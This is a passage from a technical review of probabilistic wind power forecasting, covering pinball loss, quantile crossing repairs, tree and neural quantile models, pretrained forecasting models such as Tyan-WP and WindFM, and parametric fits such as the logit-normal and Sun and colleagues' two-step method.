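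Methods for forecasting wind speed don't always work for power. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, kept wind speed forecasts from going negative in two ways. For quantile regression, they modelled the logarithm of the speed plus a small constant. Their parametric alternative was a normal distribution truncated at zero, which removes the part below zero and scales up the rest. Truncation leaves no probability at exactly zero, which is acceptable for speed but not for power, because a farm produces nothing whenever the wind is below cut-in speed. A power forecast has to move the probability below zero to zero itself.

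### Quantile crossing

When a forecaster fits each level separately, nothing keeps the quantiles in order. Suppose the fitted lines for the imaginary farm, with *x* as the predicted wind speed in metres per second, are

level 0.8: 20 + 5*x*, and level 0.9: 32 + 4*x*.

At a wind speed of 8 metres per second, the predicted 80% and 90% quantiles are 60 and 64 MW, which is fine. At 14 metres per second, they are 90 and 88 MW. The forecast then gives an 80% chance of 90 MW or less and a 90% chance of 88 MW or less, so the implied probability of an output between 88 and 90 MW is minus 10%.

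True quantiles can't cross, so crossing is always a sign of error. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon distinguish two causes in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007). With limited data, random errors in the estimates can be larger than the gap between neighbouring quantiles. If the model has the wrong form, such as straight lines for a curved relationship, the crossing can persist however much data there is. In that case, they recommend using a more flexible model before repairing the output.

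The most common repair is to sort the values. In the example, the 0.8 quantile becomes 88 MW and the 0.9 quantile becomes 90 MW. Bruninx and colleagues did this after training their quantile models for the Belgian offshore farms.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the total error of the estimated quantiles. Suppose the estimates are 90 and 88 MW and the true values are 85 and 91 MW. Sorting the estimates reduces the errors from 5 and 3 MW to 3 and 1 MW. In general, pairing the smaller estimate with the smaller true value and the larger with the larger gives a total error no greater than the opposite pairing. Any list can be sorted by swapping neighbours that are out of order, and no such swap increases the total. The same holds for squared errors and higher powers.

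Fakoor and colleagues prove a similar result for the summed pinball loss, and this one is easy to verify. The pinball loss at level τ equals τ(*y* − *q*) plus the amount, if any, by which *q* exceeds *y*. Swapping two forecasts leaves the sum of those excess amounts unchanged, so only the τ(*y* − *q*) terms change the total. Swapping two crossed forecasts therefore lowers the summed loss by the difference between their levels times the size of the crossing. Here the reduction is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 MW, whether the farm produces 5 MW or 95 MW.

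Hatalis and colleagues objected that reordering lacks a strong theoretical foundation and may produce inappropriate quantiles. The two proofs provide that foundation, but the second concern is partly justified. If the true values are 80 and 84 MW, sorting reduces the error at level 0.8 from 10 to 8 MW but increases it at level 0.9 from 4 to 6 MW. The guarantee applies only to the set as a whole, and sorted quantiles can still be badly calibrated.

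Another repair, isotonic projection, finds the ordered list closest to the original in squared distance. It would set both quantiles to 89 MW, which implies a 10% chance that output will be almost exactly 89 MW. Fakoor and colleagues show that projection can't increase the summed pinball loss either. In an example based on earnings data, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting worked considerably better than projection.

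Forecasters can also discourage crossing during training. Hatalis and colleagues added a penalty to a neural network's loss equal to 1,000 times the square of any crossing, with power measured as a share of capacity. The 2 MW crossing on the 100 MW farm would therefore add 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4, nearly ten times the network's average pinball loss of 0.042. But a penalty applies only to the inputs used in training, so the quantiles can still cross in new weather. Fakoor and colleagues therefore combine a penalty with sorting or a similar step.

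Kocsis and Baran instead added strict constraints to the linear programme that fits the quantiles. Constraints can improve accuracy because they stop the model from fitting some of the noise, but they take more computation. If the forecaster imposes them only at chosen inputs, they guarantee the order of the quantiles only at those inputs.

Other models can't produce quantile crossings. One design predicts the lowest quantile, such as 18 MW, and then a series of non-negative increases, such as 27 MW and 31 MW. Another, which Hatalis and colleagues considered too complex for their purpose, takes the level τ as an extra input and restricts the network's weights so that the output can only rise with τ. A model that predicts the parameters of a valid probability distribution also keeps its quantiles in order, but it has to assume the distribution's shape.

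### Giving some levels more weight

The CRPS weights all quantile levels equally, which suits few users exactly. In the flood problem that Laio and Tamea studied, the ratio of protection cost to flood damage determines which quantile matters, and the CRPS is the average cost over all possible ratios. Floods usually cost far more than protection, so Laio and Tamea argued that the CRPS gives too much weight to the lower half of the distribution. They preferred to plot the average loss at each level so that users could check the level relevant to them.

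A weighted score is the other option. It multiplies the pinball loss at each level by a weight *v*(τ) that is never negative:

2 ∫ *v*(τ) ρ(*y* − *q*(τ)) dτ.

With *v*(τ) = (1 − τ)², for example, level 0.1 has a weight of 0.81 and level 0.9 only 0.01, which suits an operator worried about low output. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, show that such scores remain proper. This is because the average loss at each level is lowest at the true quantile, and multiplying it by a fixed positive weight doesn't move that minimum. If the weight is zero over some range of levels, errors there don't affect the score.

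Scoring only the hours in which output turned out to be very low would favour a forecaster who predicts very low output every day, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, avoid it with a score that includes every case but integrates the squared gap in the CRPS only beyond a threshold. In their comparison of weather models, which included wind speed, the ranking stayed largely the same across thresholds. Such a threshold is a fixed value, such as 80 MW, whereas a weight on quantile levels emphasises the same part of every hour's distribution, whatever the megawatts.

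Weights affect training only when the quantiles share parameters. If each level has its own separate model, multiplying its loss by 5 doesn't change where the minimum is. In a shared network, a better fit at one level may worsen the fit at another, and the weights determine the balance between them. Weighting also removes the guarantee that sorting lowers the total loss. If only level 0.8 has a nonzero weight and the farm produces 95 MW, sorting that lowers the 0.8 quantile from 90 to 88 MW raises the loss from 4 to 5.6 MW.

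### What hourly quantiles leave out

A complete distribution for every hour still doesn't describe how the hours depend on each other. Suppose the farm has a 10% chance of producing 18 MW or less at noon and the same chance at 1 pm. The chance of low output in both hours is 10% if their outputs always rise and fall together, but 1% if they are independent. The hourly quantiles and the expected sum of the hourly pinball losses are the same in both cases, but someone deciding how much energy to keep in a battery needs to know which is true.

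The same applies to several sites. Suppose two farms' outputs each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 15 MW. Each farm's 0.1 quantile is 30.8 MW. If the farms are perfectly correlated, the 0.1 quantile of their combined output is the sum, 61.6 MW. If they are independent, it is 72.8 MW, because a bad hour at one farm often coincides with a better hour at the other. In that case, adding the two farms' quantiles would overstate the portfolio's risk.

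*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, lists methods that can supply the missing dependence. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing them, so a forecaster can add it to quantiles a model has already produced. Scenario methods instead generate whole sequences of possible outputs, such as 24 hourly values for the next day.

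## Models trained on the pinball loss

A forecaster can use the pinball loss to train different kinds of function that turn a weather forecast into a quantile, such as a straight line, a few hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters. The choice affects how hard it is to minimize the loss and what goes wrong when data are scarce.

### Linear and spline quantile regression

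Linear quantile regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. With predicted wind speed *x* as the only input, the linear programme for fitting it is to

minimise Σ [τ*uᵢ*⁺ + (1 − τ)*uᵢ*⁻], subject to *yᵢ* = *a* + *bxᵢ* + *uᵢ*⁺ − *uᵢ*⁻ for every hour *i*.

Here *u*⁺ and *u*⁻ are the parts of each error above and below the line, and both are at least zero. A year of hourly data gives 8,760 equations, which a standard solver handles easily. The solver finds the lowest possible loss and has no step size to tune.

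Splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces, fit the power curve much better than a straight line does. The forecaster computes several fixed spline functions of the wind speed and uses them as extra inputs. The quantile is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so fitting the model is still a linear programme. Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen used splines this way to add quantiles to an existing point forecasting system.

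A spline model is least reliable at the ends of the wind speed range, where few past hours constrain the curve. The usual version also adds a curve for wind speed to a curve for wind direction, so it can't represent the effect of a hill that slows the wind from only one direction. The forecaster can include products of the speed and direction functions, but the number of coefficients then grows quickly.

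A fitted model also goes out of date when the farm gains turbines or the weather service upgrades its forecasting model. Adaptive quantile regression, one of the two methods in the Klim comparison, solves the linear programme again as new measurements replace old ones. One new hour of data rarely changes the solution much, so a solver that starts from the previous solution needs only a few steps.

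A method that needs less computation adjusts the quantile forecast a little after every outcome. At level 0.9, it might raise the forecast by 0.9 MW whenever the output exceeds it and lower it by 0.1 MW otherwise. These steps cancel when one output in ten is above the forecast. Larger steps adapt faster to a change at the farm, but they also make the forecast fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

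### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts past hours into groups, called leaves, using tests such as whether the predicted wind speed is above 9 metres per second. Every hour in a leaf gets the same value. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors in the total of the trees before it. The trees can use dozens of inputs in any units, and they can find combinations of speed and direction that the modeller hasn't specified in advance.

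Most boosting software computes each correction from the first two derivatives of the loss. The standard correction for a leaf is minus the sum of the first derivatives divided by the sum of the second derivatives. The first derivative of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast is −τ if the output was above the forecast and 1 − τ if it was below, whatever the distance. The second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the formula divides by zero.

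The usual solution is to use the first derivatives only to choose the splits. The software then sets each leaf to the τ-quantile of its remaining errors (output minus current forecast), which is the correction that minimises the pinball loss in that leaf. If a leaf holds five hours with errors of −12, −5, 3, 8 and 20 MW, the best correction at level 0.7 is 8 MW. The software adds only a fraction of this correction, perhaps a tenth, so that no single tree has too much influence.

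A cruder solution replaces the missing second derivative with 1. The correction for the same leaf is then (3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3)/5 = 0.3, in whatever unit the forecaster uses. In megawatts, this correction is so small that the model needs a great many trees to fit the data. If power is instead expressed as a share of capacity, the correction is 30 MW on the imaginary 100 MW farm, which is far too large.

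Forecasters often train a separate boosted model for each quantile level. One model can serve several levels if the training data include each past hour once per level, with the level as an additional input. A leaf may then contain rows for different levels, and the correction that minimises their total loss is the quantile of their errors at their average level. If a leaf has equal numbers of rows for levels 0.8 and 0.9, the correction is the 0.85 quantile. The forecasts for two levels differ only if some tree splits on the level. Some software can force the forecast never to fall as the level rises, so the quantiles cannot cross.

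Extreme quantiles are difficult for trees to estimate. In a leaf with 50 hours, the 0.99 quantile of the errors is the largest one, so a single unusual hour can determine the correction. Trees also can't continue a trend beyond their training data, because any wind speed above the highest split ends up in the same leaf.

### Quantile regression forests

Quantile regression forests also consist of decision trees, but the trees do not minimise the pinball loss. Each tree usually chooses its splits to reduce squared error, and its leaves keep the past outputs instead of a single value. To forecast a new hour, the forecaster collects the outputs stored in the leaf that the hour reaches in each tree. Outputs that share a leaf with the new hour in many trees get large weights. The forecaster then sorts the outputs from smallest to largest and adds up their weights. The output at which the sum reaches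 τ is the forecast of the τ-quantile.

One forest therefore provides quantiles at every level, including levels not chosen before training, and these quantiles can't cross. They also can't leave the range of past outputs. This keeps them between zero and full capacity, but it also means they can't exceed the old maximum after a farm expands, unless the forecaster models output as a share of capacity.

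A forest that splits by squared error can miss differences in spread. Suppose output is between 45 and 55 MW in a steady west wind and between 20 and 80 MW in a gusty east wind, with a mean of 50 MW in both. Splitting on wind direction does not reduce the squared error, so the criterion does not favor that split. A boosted model for level 0.9 would split on direction immediately, because nearly all the outputs above its forecast come with an east wind.

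### Neural networks and the kink at zero

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units and learns the weights between them. To predict several quantiles, it needs only one output per quantile in the last layer and the average of their pinball losses as the training objective. The quantiles share the earlier layers, so what the network learns about the power curve at the median also helps it predict the 0.95 quantile. This basic design does not keep the quantiles in order, so a higher quantile can be predicted to lie below a lower one.

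Wan and colleagues (2017) fitted such a network with a linear programme, in a method called direct quantile regression. They used an extreme learning machine, a network whose hidden layer has random weights that never change. Only the last layer's weights are fitted, and the quantiles are linear in those weights. The solver again finds the lowest loss possible with the random features, but training can't improve those features.

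Ordinary training instead moves all the weights in small steps down the slope of the loss. The pinball loss has no slope where the forecast equals the outcome, but exact ties are rare, and software can use any value between the slopes on either side. A more practical problem is that the slope doesn't shrink as the forecast approaches the outcome, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting. For this reason, developers usually shorten the steps as training goes on.

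Hatalis and colleagues chose to remove the kink. They adopted a smoothed loss that Zheng had proposed for quantile regression. With *u* for the outcome minus the forecast, it is

*S*(*u*) = τ*u* + *a* log(1 + exp(−*u*/*a*)),

where *a* is a small positive number. If *u* is large and positive, the logarithm is close to zero and τ*u* remains. If *u* is large and negative, the second term is close to −*u* and the total is (τ − 1)*u*. Both match the pinball loss. The gap is widest at *u* = 0, where the smoothed loss is *a* log 2, or about 0.69*a*, instead of zero.

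Smoothing moves the minimum slightly. The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to the forecast *q* is

1/(1 + exp((*y* − *q*)/*a*)) − τ.

For the plain pinball loss, the first term is 1 when the outcome is below the forecast and 0 when it is above. In the smoothed loss, it changes gradually from one to the other and equals the probability that *y* plus logistic noise with scale *a* is at or below *q*. A network that minimises the smoothed loss therefore estimates the quantiles of output plus noise.

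Hatalis and colleagues set *a* to 0.01, with power measured as a share of capacity. On a 100 MW farm, this corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 MW. If the output has a standard deviation of 15 MW, the noise raises that to only 15.1 MW. But on a calm day when the farm is certain to produce nothing, the best quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.9 become −2.2 and 2.2 MW instead of zero.

The standard formula for boosted trees still fails with the smoothed loss, even though that loss has a second derivative. With *a* at 1 MW, the second derivative is about 0.00005 when the output is 10 MW above the forecast, so at level 0.9 the formula would give a correction of roughly 20,000 MW.

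### The smooth pinball neural network

In *Smooth Pinball Neural Network for Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Power*, Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2017) tested the smoothed loss on data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. The data include hourly output and predicted wind at 10 and 100 metres above the ground for ten wind farms in 2012 and 2013. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and twelve inputs, including wind speed, wind direction and the time of day. For each month of 2013, Hatalis and colleagues trained the network on the previous two months, then forecast 18 quantiles for every hour.

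They compared it with five benchmarks. Three use no weather forecast: a uniform distribution from zero to full capacity, a normal distribution based on the last 24 hours (persistence), and climatology. The other two are linear quantile regression and support vector quantile regression, a flexible method that requires solving a quadratic programme. The table gives the average pinball loss over the ten farms, as a share of capacity.

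| Method | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.128 |
| Persistence | 0.090 |
| Climatology | 0.089 |
| Support vector quantile regression | 0.049 |
| Linear quantile regression | 0.048 |
| Smooth pinball neural network | 0.045 |

The network had the lowest loss at every farm. But linear quantile regression reduced the loss by 46% compared with climatology, and the network reduced it by only another 6%. Most of the benefit came from using a weather forecast at all. The two models had nearly the same average error in interval coverage, at 3.7 percentage points for the network and 3.9 for linear quantile regression.

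The network in the table starts training with evenly spaced quantiles, which is meant to prevent crossing. Without the even spacing, the loss was barely higher, but at some farms the network's quantiles crossed more often than those of linear quantile regression.

In 2019, Hatalis and colleagues published a version with up to two hidden layers, twelve months of training data and a penalty for quantile crossing. Its average loss of 0.042 isn't directly comparable with the 0.045 in the table, because it covers 99 quantile levels instead of 18. The text describes a penalty on crossed quantiles, but the printed formula penalises quantiles that are in the right order, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the penalty.

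At one farm in the same study, the coverage of the support vector intervals fell short of the stated level by as much as 40 percentage points, while the network and linear quantile regression stayed within about 3 points. Hatalis and colleagues blame overfitting, which is a risk with flexible models. They say the support vector model followed its training data so closely that its intervals were much too narrow for new hours.

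In *Probabilistic wind power forecasting combining deep learning architectures*, Arends, Watson and colleagues (2020) reused the smoothed loss to forecast the total wind output of four Swedish price regions. Their network used image-recognition layers to process maps of predicted wind speed on a grid of 71 by 169 points. They compared three designs for these layers, using only ten months of training data. The smallest had an average percentage error of 8.5%, against 16.2% and 18.7% for the larger two.

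Minor settings also affected the results. When Arends and colleagues halved the batch size, the number of hours the network processes before each adjustment, the pinball loss rose by 15% in one region and fell by 7% in another. They also had to cap the quantiles so that they could not exceed the installed capacity.

### Tyan-WP, a pretrained model for wind power

The models described so far all need past output from the farm, which a new farm doesn't have. A pretrained model, or foundation model, learns from thousands of other series and then forecasts for a new site without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

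In *Tyan-WP*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built such a model for wind power alone. It forecasts the next four hours in 15-minute steps, at nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, without using a weather forecast. Its inputs are the site's power and weather measurements for the past 16 hours, the date and time, and the site's coordinates, terrain and ecological region.

The model cuts the 16 hours into eight blocks of two hours and turns each block into two lists of numbers, one for power and one for weather. A fusion step then removes from the weather data any information that the recent power data also contains, and blends the rest with the power data. Ten further layers process the blocks. Each layer contains six small networks, called experts, and a router that selects two of them for each block. The last layer outputs all 144 numbers at once, nine quantiles for each of 16 time steps.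 The model has 35.5 million parameters and uses about 14.5 million of them in any one forecast.

Huang and colleagues trained Tyan-WP on the pinball loss, averaged over the nine levels and 16 steps. They added a small term that stops the router from sending everything to the same experts. They did not smooth the loss, so the kink evidently doesn't prevent training a large network. One of their test scores, the average quantile loss (AQL), is the same average pinball loss they used for training, at the same nine levels.

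The training data came from the WIND Toolkit, a set of simulated weather and power records for sites across the United States. Huang and colleagues trained on 2007 to 2012 records from 126,565 sites and kept other sites for testing. The table compares Tyan-WP with the strongest competitor in each test, with values in megawatts.

| Test | Strongest competitor | AQL: competitor | AQL: Tyan-WP | CRPS: competitor | CRPS: Tyan-WP |
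|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simulated US sites, 2013 | PatchTST, trained at each site | 0.799 | 0.661 | 1.496 | 1.227 |
| 127 simulated US sites, 2013 | TiRex, pretrained on general data | 0.768 | 0.601 | 1.435 | 1.117 |
| 6 real turbines at Kelmarsh, UK, 2024 | TiRex, pretrained on general data | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.159 |

The last row is much lower because the Kelmarsh turbines have a capacity of 2.05 MW, compared with 16 MW for the simulated sites. Tyan-WP's CRPS was about 7% of capacity at the 127 US sites and 8% at Kelmarsh.

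Tyan-WP made large gains only on simulated data. Its CRPS was 22% lower than TiRex's at the 127 simulated US sites, but only 2% lower at Kelmarsh. The simulated tests favoured Tyan-WP because it had trained on thousands of other sites in the same simulation and because it received past weather, while all but one of the general models received only past power. The models trained at each site had only one year of data.

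The result at Kelmarsh is still useful, since the model had not been trained on data from real turbines. But all six turbines stand in one wind farm, and a 2% gain there could easily disappear at another. The comparison also includes neither linear quantile regression nor a persistence forecast, which is hard to beat over the first hour or so. An operator would normally have a weather forecast too, which can help even at lead times under four hours.

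### Other pretrained models on wind data

Many general pretrained models also use the pinball loss. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists TimesFM, TiRex, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2 among those that minimise it, although *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes TimesFM's objective as a mixture of pinball loss and squared error. According to *Chronos-2* (2026), the original Chronos learned by minimising cross-entropy, a form of log score, to predict which of many small ranges the next value would fall in. Its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles directly and train on the pinball loss. Chronos-2's training data include 337 wind farm series.

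*WindFM* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier model made only for wind, was scored by the pinball loss but not trained on it. It also used the WIND Toolkit. Each time step of power and weather was converted into a code, and a network of 8.1 million parameters was trained to give the next code a high probability. To forecast, the model generates 100 possible futures and sorts them to get the quantiles.

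At seven simulated sites outside its training data, WindFM's average CRPS was 12% lower than that of the best version of the original Chronos, and its average pinball loss was 11% lower. The forecast horizons ranged from 12 hours to more than five days, again without a weather forecast. Few operators would forecast that far ahead from past measurements alone. Fan and colleagues also tested WindFM on real data from Inner Mongolia, but reported only its point forecast errors there.

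*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested five general pretrained models on simulated wind farms in Texas. Without local training, the average error of the day-ahead point forecasts was between 8.7% and 12.1% of peak output, which Za'ter and Hodge considered too high for practical use. Training on a year of local data reduced it to between 3.8% and 4.9%. They calculated the CRPS only for the locally trained models. Chronos-Bolt had the best score for wind, 2.02% of capacity, compared with 2.30% for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which they trained from scratch on the pinball loss.

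These figures need confirmation. An average error of 4% would be remarkably low for day-ahead forecasts at single sites, and the main comparison used no weather forecast. The errors for wind and solar power also track each other more closely than they should for such different energy sources. For all ten models and every amount of training data, the average error is between 0.12 and 0.23 percentage points higher for wind than for solar.

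### The same loss in different models

For a given quantile level, the pinball loss determines what a model estimates and how heavily it is penalized for forecasting too high or too low. The model determines which past hours are treated as comparable to the hour being forecast. A boosted tree groups hours that fall in the same leaf. In a linear model, every past hour influences the forecast through the same few coefficients, while a neural network learns a measure of similarity. The loss can't supply information that the inputs lack, and it doesn't prevent overfitting.

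*SPECTRA* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much the model matters. It takes five networks designed for point forecasts, gives each the same kind of output layer with 99 quantiles, and trains them all on the pinball loss. The table gives their CRPS for wind power, averaged over forecasts of 12, 24 and 36 hours, as a share of average output rather than capacity.

| Network | 2014 competition data | Open Power System Data |
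|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.464 | 0.412 |
| PatchTST | 0.467 | 0.404 |
| TimeXer | 0.473 | 0.435 |
| TiDE | 0.567 | 0.529 |
| Autoformer | 0.603 | 0.582 |

Among networks trained with the same loss, the worst score was 30% higher than the best on the first dataset and 44% higher on the second. Complexity did not explain the ranking, since DLinear, little more than a linear model, came first on one dataset and second on the other. Ye and colleagues' own network, which is far more elaborate and has an extra term in its loss, scored 0.462 and 0.406, nearly the same as DLinear and PatchTST.

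Huang and colleagues ran a similar test within a single model, Tyan-WP. When they replaced its experts with one ordinary network and kept the same loss and data, the CRPS rose by 0.6% at the simulated US sites. At Kelmarsh it rose by 20%, which would have put Tyan-WP behind five of the six general models with probabilistic forecasts.

A better score is weak evidence of a better training loss when the models also differ in other ways. Tyan-WP beat TiRex although both were trained on the pinball loss, and WindFM beat the original Chronos although neither was. In both cases, the winner had been trained on wind data and received past weather as an input.

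## Fitting a parametric distribution by minimising pinball loss

A forecaster can also choose the shape of the distribution in advance and use the pinball loss to fit only its parameters. With a Gaussian shape, a mean of 45 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW determine every quantile of the imaginary 100 MW farm's output, including 19.4 MW at level 0.1 and 70.6 MW at level 0.9. Estimating these two parameters takes less data than estimating 99 separate quantiles. But if the real distribution has another shape, some quantiles will be wrong however well the forecaster fits the parameters.

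### Shapes for wind speed and wind power

The Gaussian in this example gives a 1.2% chance of negative output, and that chance is much higher on calm days. A beta distribution avoids this because it covers only the range from zero to full capacity. It can also be skewed towards either end. It still gives no probability to an output of exactly zero, so the forecaster has to add that probability separately.

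The Laplace distribution is symmetric like the Gaussian but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density is

*f*(*x*) = exp(−|*x* − μ|/*b*)/(2*b*),

where μ is the mean and *b* sets the spread. The standard deviation is √2 times *b*. The table gives the half-width of central intervals, in standard deviations.

| Central interval | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
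| 98% | 2.33 | 2.77 |

A Laplace shape suits a point forecast that is usually very close but occasionally far off. The shapes' 90% intervals are almost identical, so you can't tell from that interval alone which shape fits better.

Pinson (2010), in *On probabilistic forecasting of wind power time-series*, proposed a shape made for wind power, the generalised logit-normal distribution. With power *x* as a share of capacity, it assumes that the transformed value

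*y* = ln(*x*^ν/(1 − *x*^ν))

follows a Gaussian. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *y* goes from minus infinity to infinity, so the Gaussian can't break the limits on power. The number ν makes the transformation treat low and high output differently.

With ν = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for *y*, the 80% interval runs from 18.5 to 74.7 MW when the median forecast is 45 MW, and from 1.4 to 15.9 MW when the median is 5 MW. The interval becomes narrower and lopsided near zero without any extra modelling. Pinson added separate probabilities for zero output and full capacity.

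Pinson tested the distribution on forecasts ten minutes ahead at Horns Rev, a 160 MW offshore wind farm in Denmark. The CRPS was 2.01% of capacity with a Gaussian and 1.86% with the new distribution, and it fell to 1.80% when the parameters could vary with wind direction. The Gaussian version used the same spread at every level of output, which Pinson blames for its intervals being too wide on average. A Gaussian whose spread depended on the forecast output might have scored closer to the new distribution.

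Later work made the distribution more adaptable. *Adaptive Bayesian Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* (Shen, Browell and Castro-Camilo, 2025) updates ν as new data arrive. Over four years at more than 100 British wind farms, this method had better CRPS and calibration than the benchmarks. *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series* (2023) also treats the upper limit as a parameter, which helps when a farm can't reach its full capacity.

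The choice of distribution doesn't always matter much. *Continuous and Distribution-free Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting* (2022) compared Gaussian and logit-normal forecasts with more flexible models. In one test, the Gaussian intervals went well beyond the limits on power, while the logit-normal ones were sometimes needlessly wide. In a second test, at very short horizons, both had about the same CRPS as the best flexible models.

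### The two-step method of Sun and colleagues

In *Probabilistic Short-Term Wind Forecasting Based on Pinball Loss Optimization*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018) used the pinball loss to find the spread of a distribution around an existing point forecast. They tested the method at seven US sites and added an eighth in the longer journal version, *A Two-Step Short-Term Probabilistic Wind Forecasting Methodology Based on Predictive Distribution Optimization* (2018).

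The first step produces the point forecast. Neural networks, support vector regression, boosted trees and random forests each produce a forecast, and another algorithm combines them. The method uses the combined forecast as the mean of the distribution.

The second step finds the standard deviation for each past hour. A genetic algorithm tries many candidate values and recombines the best ones, searching for the value with the lowest pinball loss summed over the 99 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. In the conference paper, the candidates ranged from 0 to 10 metres per second.

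This search needs the measured wind speed, which is unknown for a future hour, so support vector regression learns to predict the best standard deviation from the point forecast alone. For a new hour, the ensemble supplies the mean and the support vector model supplies the standard deviation. These two values and the assumed shape determine the 99 quantiles. The four candidate shapes were Gaussian, gamma, Laplace and noncentral t, a skewed version of the heavy-tailed t distribution.

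Sun and colleagues forecast wind speed one hour ahead rather than wind power, so they did not have to account for the power curve or an upper limit. Each site had two to four years of hourly data. They used the first two-thirds for training, but only the last twelfth of that part to fit the model for the standard deviation. That model was therefore fitted to about 40 to 80 days of data, while the test period was eight to sixteen months.

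The table gives the average pinball loss over the 99 levels, as a percentage of each site's maximum wind speed. The last column gives the loss for persistence, which uses the latest measured speed as the forecast, without any spread. These losses are half the mean absolute errors that Sun and colleagues report.

| Site | Quantile regression | Ensemble, Laplace | Ensemble, Gaussian | Persistence, Laplace | Persistence, no spread |
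|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | 2.22 | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.81 | 2.49 |
| Megler | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| Cedar Creek | 2.03 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.85 |
| Goodnoe Hills | 1.96 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Bovina, 50 m | 2.56 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Bovina, 100 m | 2.44 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 2.35 |
| Cape May | 1.95 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Cochran | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.64 | 2.19 |

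The ensemble with a Laplace shape reduced the loss relative to quantile regression by between 7% (at Cochran) and 35% (at Cape May). The Gaussian and gamma distributions did nearly as well. The biggest gap between Laplace and Gaussian is at the 100-metre Bovina mast, but the conference paper gives the Laplace loss there as 1.68, which would leave almost no gap. The noncentral t did much worse, with a loss of up to 3.41.

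Quantile regression was better calibrated overall. Its intervals were much wider than the Laplace ones, which implies that the Laplace intervals were too narrow. Sun and colleagues add that the two methods were about equally reliable for the 90% interval, which they consider more important for running a power system.

### A weak baseline and a missing comparison

Persistence with a fitted Laplace spread also beat quantile regression at all eight sites, so the machine-learning ensemble can't be the main reason for the improvement. Compared with persistence using the same shape, the ensemble reduced the loss by only 2 to 5% at seven sites and increased it by 7% at Cedar Creek. Blending seems to have added nothing, since the journal paper lists the errors of 14 single algorithms, and the best of them matches the ensemble at every site to the precision reported. At seven sites, that algorithm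 is support vector regression with a linear kernel.

Quantile regression even had a higher loss than persistence with no spread at four sites, and the same loss at a fifth. If the latest wind speed is one of its inputs, a linear quantile model can copy persistence exactly, with a slope of one and an intercept of zero, and it can add any fixed spread by changing the intercept at each level. Its training loss therefore can't be higher than that of persistence, and with thousands of training hours, its loss on new data should rarely be higher either. Neither paper lists the inputs to quantile regression, but probably either the latest speed was missing or something went wrong in the fitting.

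The control "without optimisation" is no harder to beat. Sun and colleagues drew each standard deviation at random between the smallest and largest optimised values, and averaged the loss over 30 repetitions. The optimised values range from nearly zero to several metres per second, so many of the random ones are far too large. At all eight sites, the control had a higher loss than the ensemble's point forecast with no spread.

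The control therefore shows only that a sensible spread is better than an arbitrary one. A forecaster could also have used the standard deviation of past errors, or maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the past outcomes most probable. *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons* (2025) describes fitting parametric distributions by maximum likelihood, which it does by minimising the log score. Sun and colleagues justified their method by arguing that existing ways of estimating parameters don't optimise the evaluation metric, but they didn't compare their method with any of these alternatives.

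They also found that the pinball loss rose almost linearly with the mean absolute error across the 14 algorithms, and concluded that a better point forecast will very likely give a better probabilistic one. Most of this pattern is mathematically expected, because when the forecast has the right spread, the average pinball loss is 0.375 times the mean absolute error for Laplace errors and 0.354 times for Gaussian errors. At Boulder, the best algorithm's ratio was 0.36. The losses listed for Cochran are almost the same as those for the 50-metre Bovina mast, which looks like a copying mistake.

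### The best standard deviation for a single error

In the second step, the genetic algorithm chooses each hour's standard deviation from only one error, a weakness that neither paper discusses. For a Gaussian, a short calculation gives the standard deviation the algorithm should find.

Let *e* be the outcome minus the point forecast. The average pinball loss over all levels is half the CRPS, so the best standard deviation σ is the one that minimises the CRPS. Gneiting, Larson and colleagues (2004), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*, give the formula for a Gaussian, which rearranges to

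CRPS = *e*[2Φ(*e*/σ) − 1] + 2σφ(*e*/σ) − σ/√π.

Here φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ is its cumulative distribution. When we differentiate with respect to σ, most terms cancel and leave

2φ(*e*/σ) − 1/√π.

This is zero when exp(−*e*²/(2σ²)) = 1/√2, or *e*²/σ² = ln 2. The best standard deviation is therefore

σ = |*e*|/√(ln 2) ≈ 1.20|*e*|.

The gradient formula in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) gives the same answer for a mixture with one component. Using 99 quantile levels instead of all of them makes little difference.

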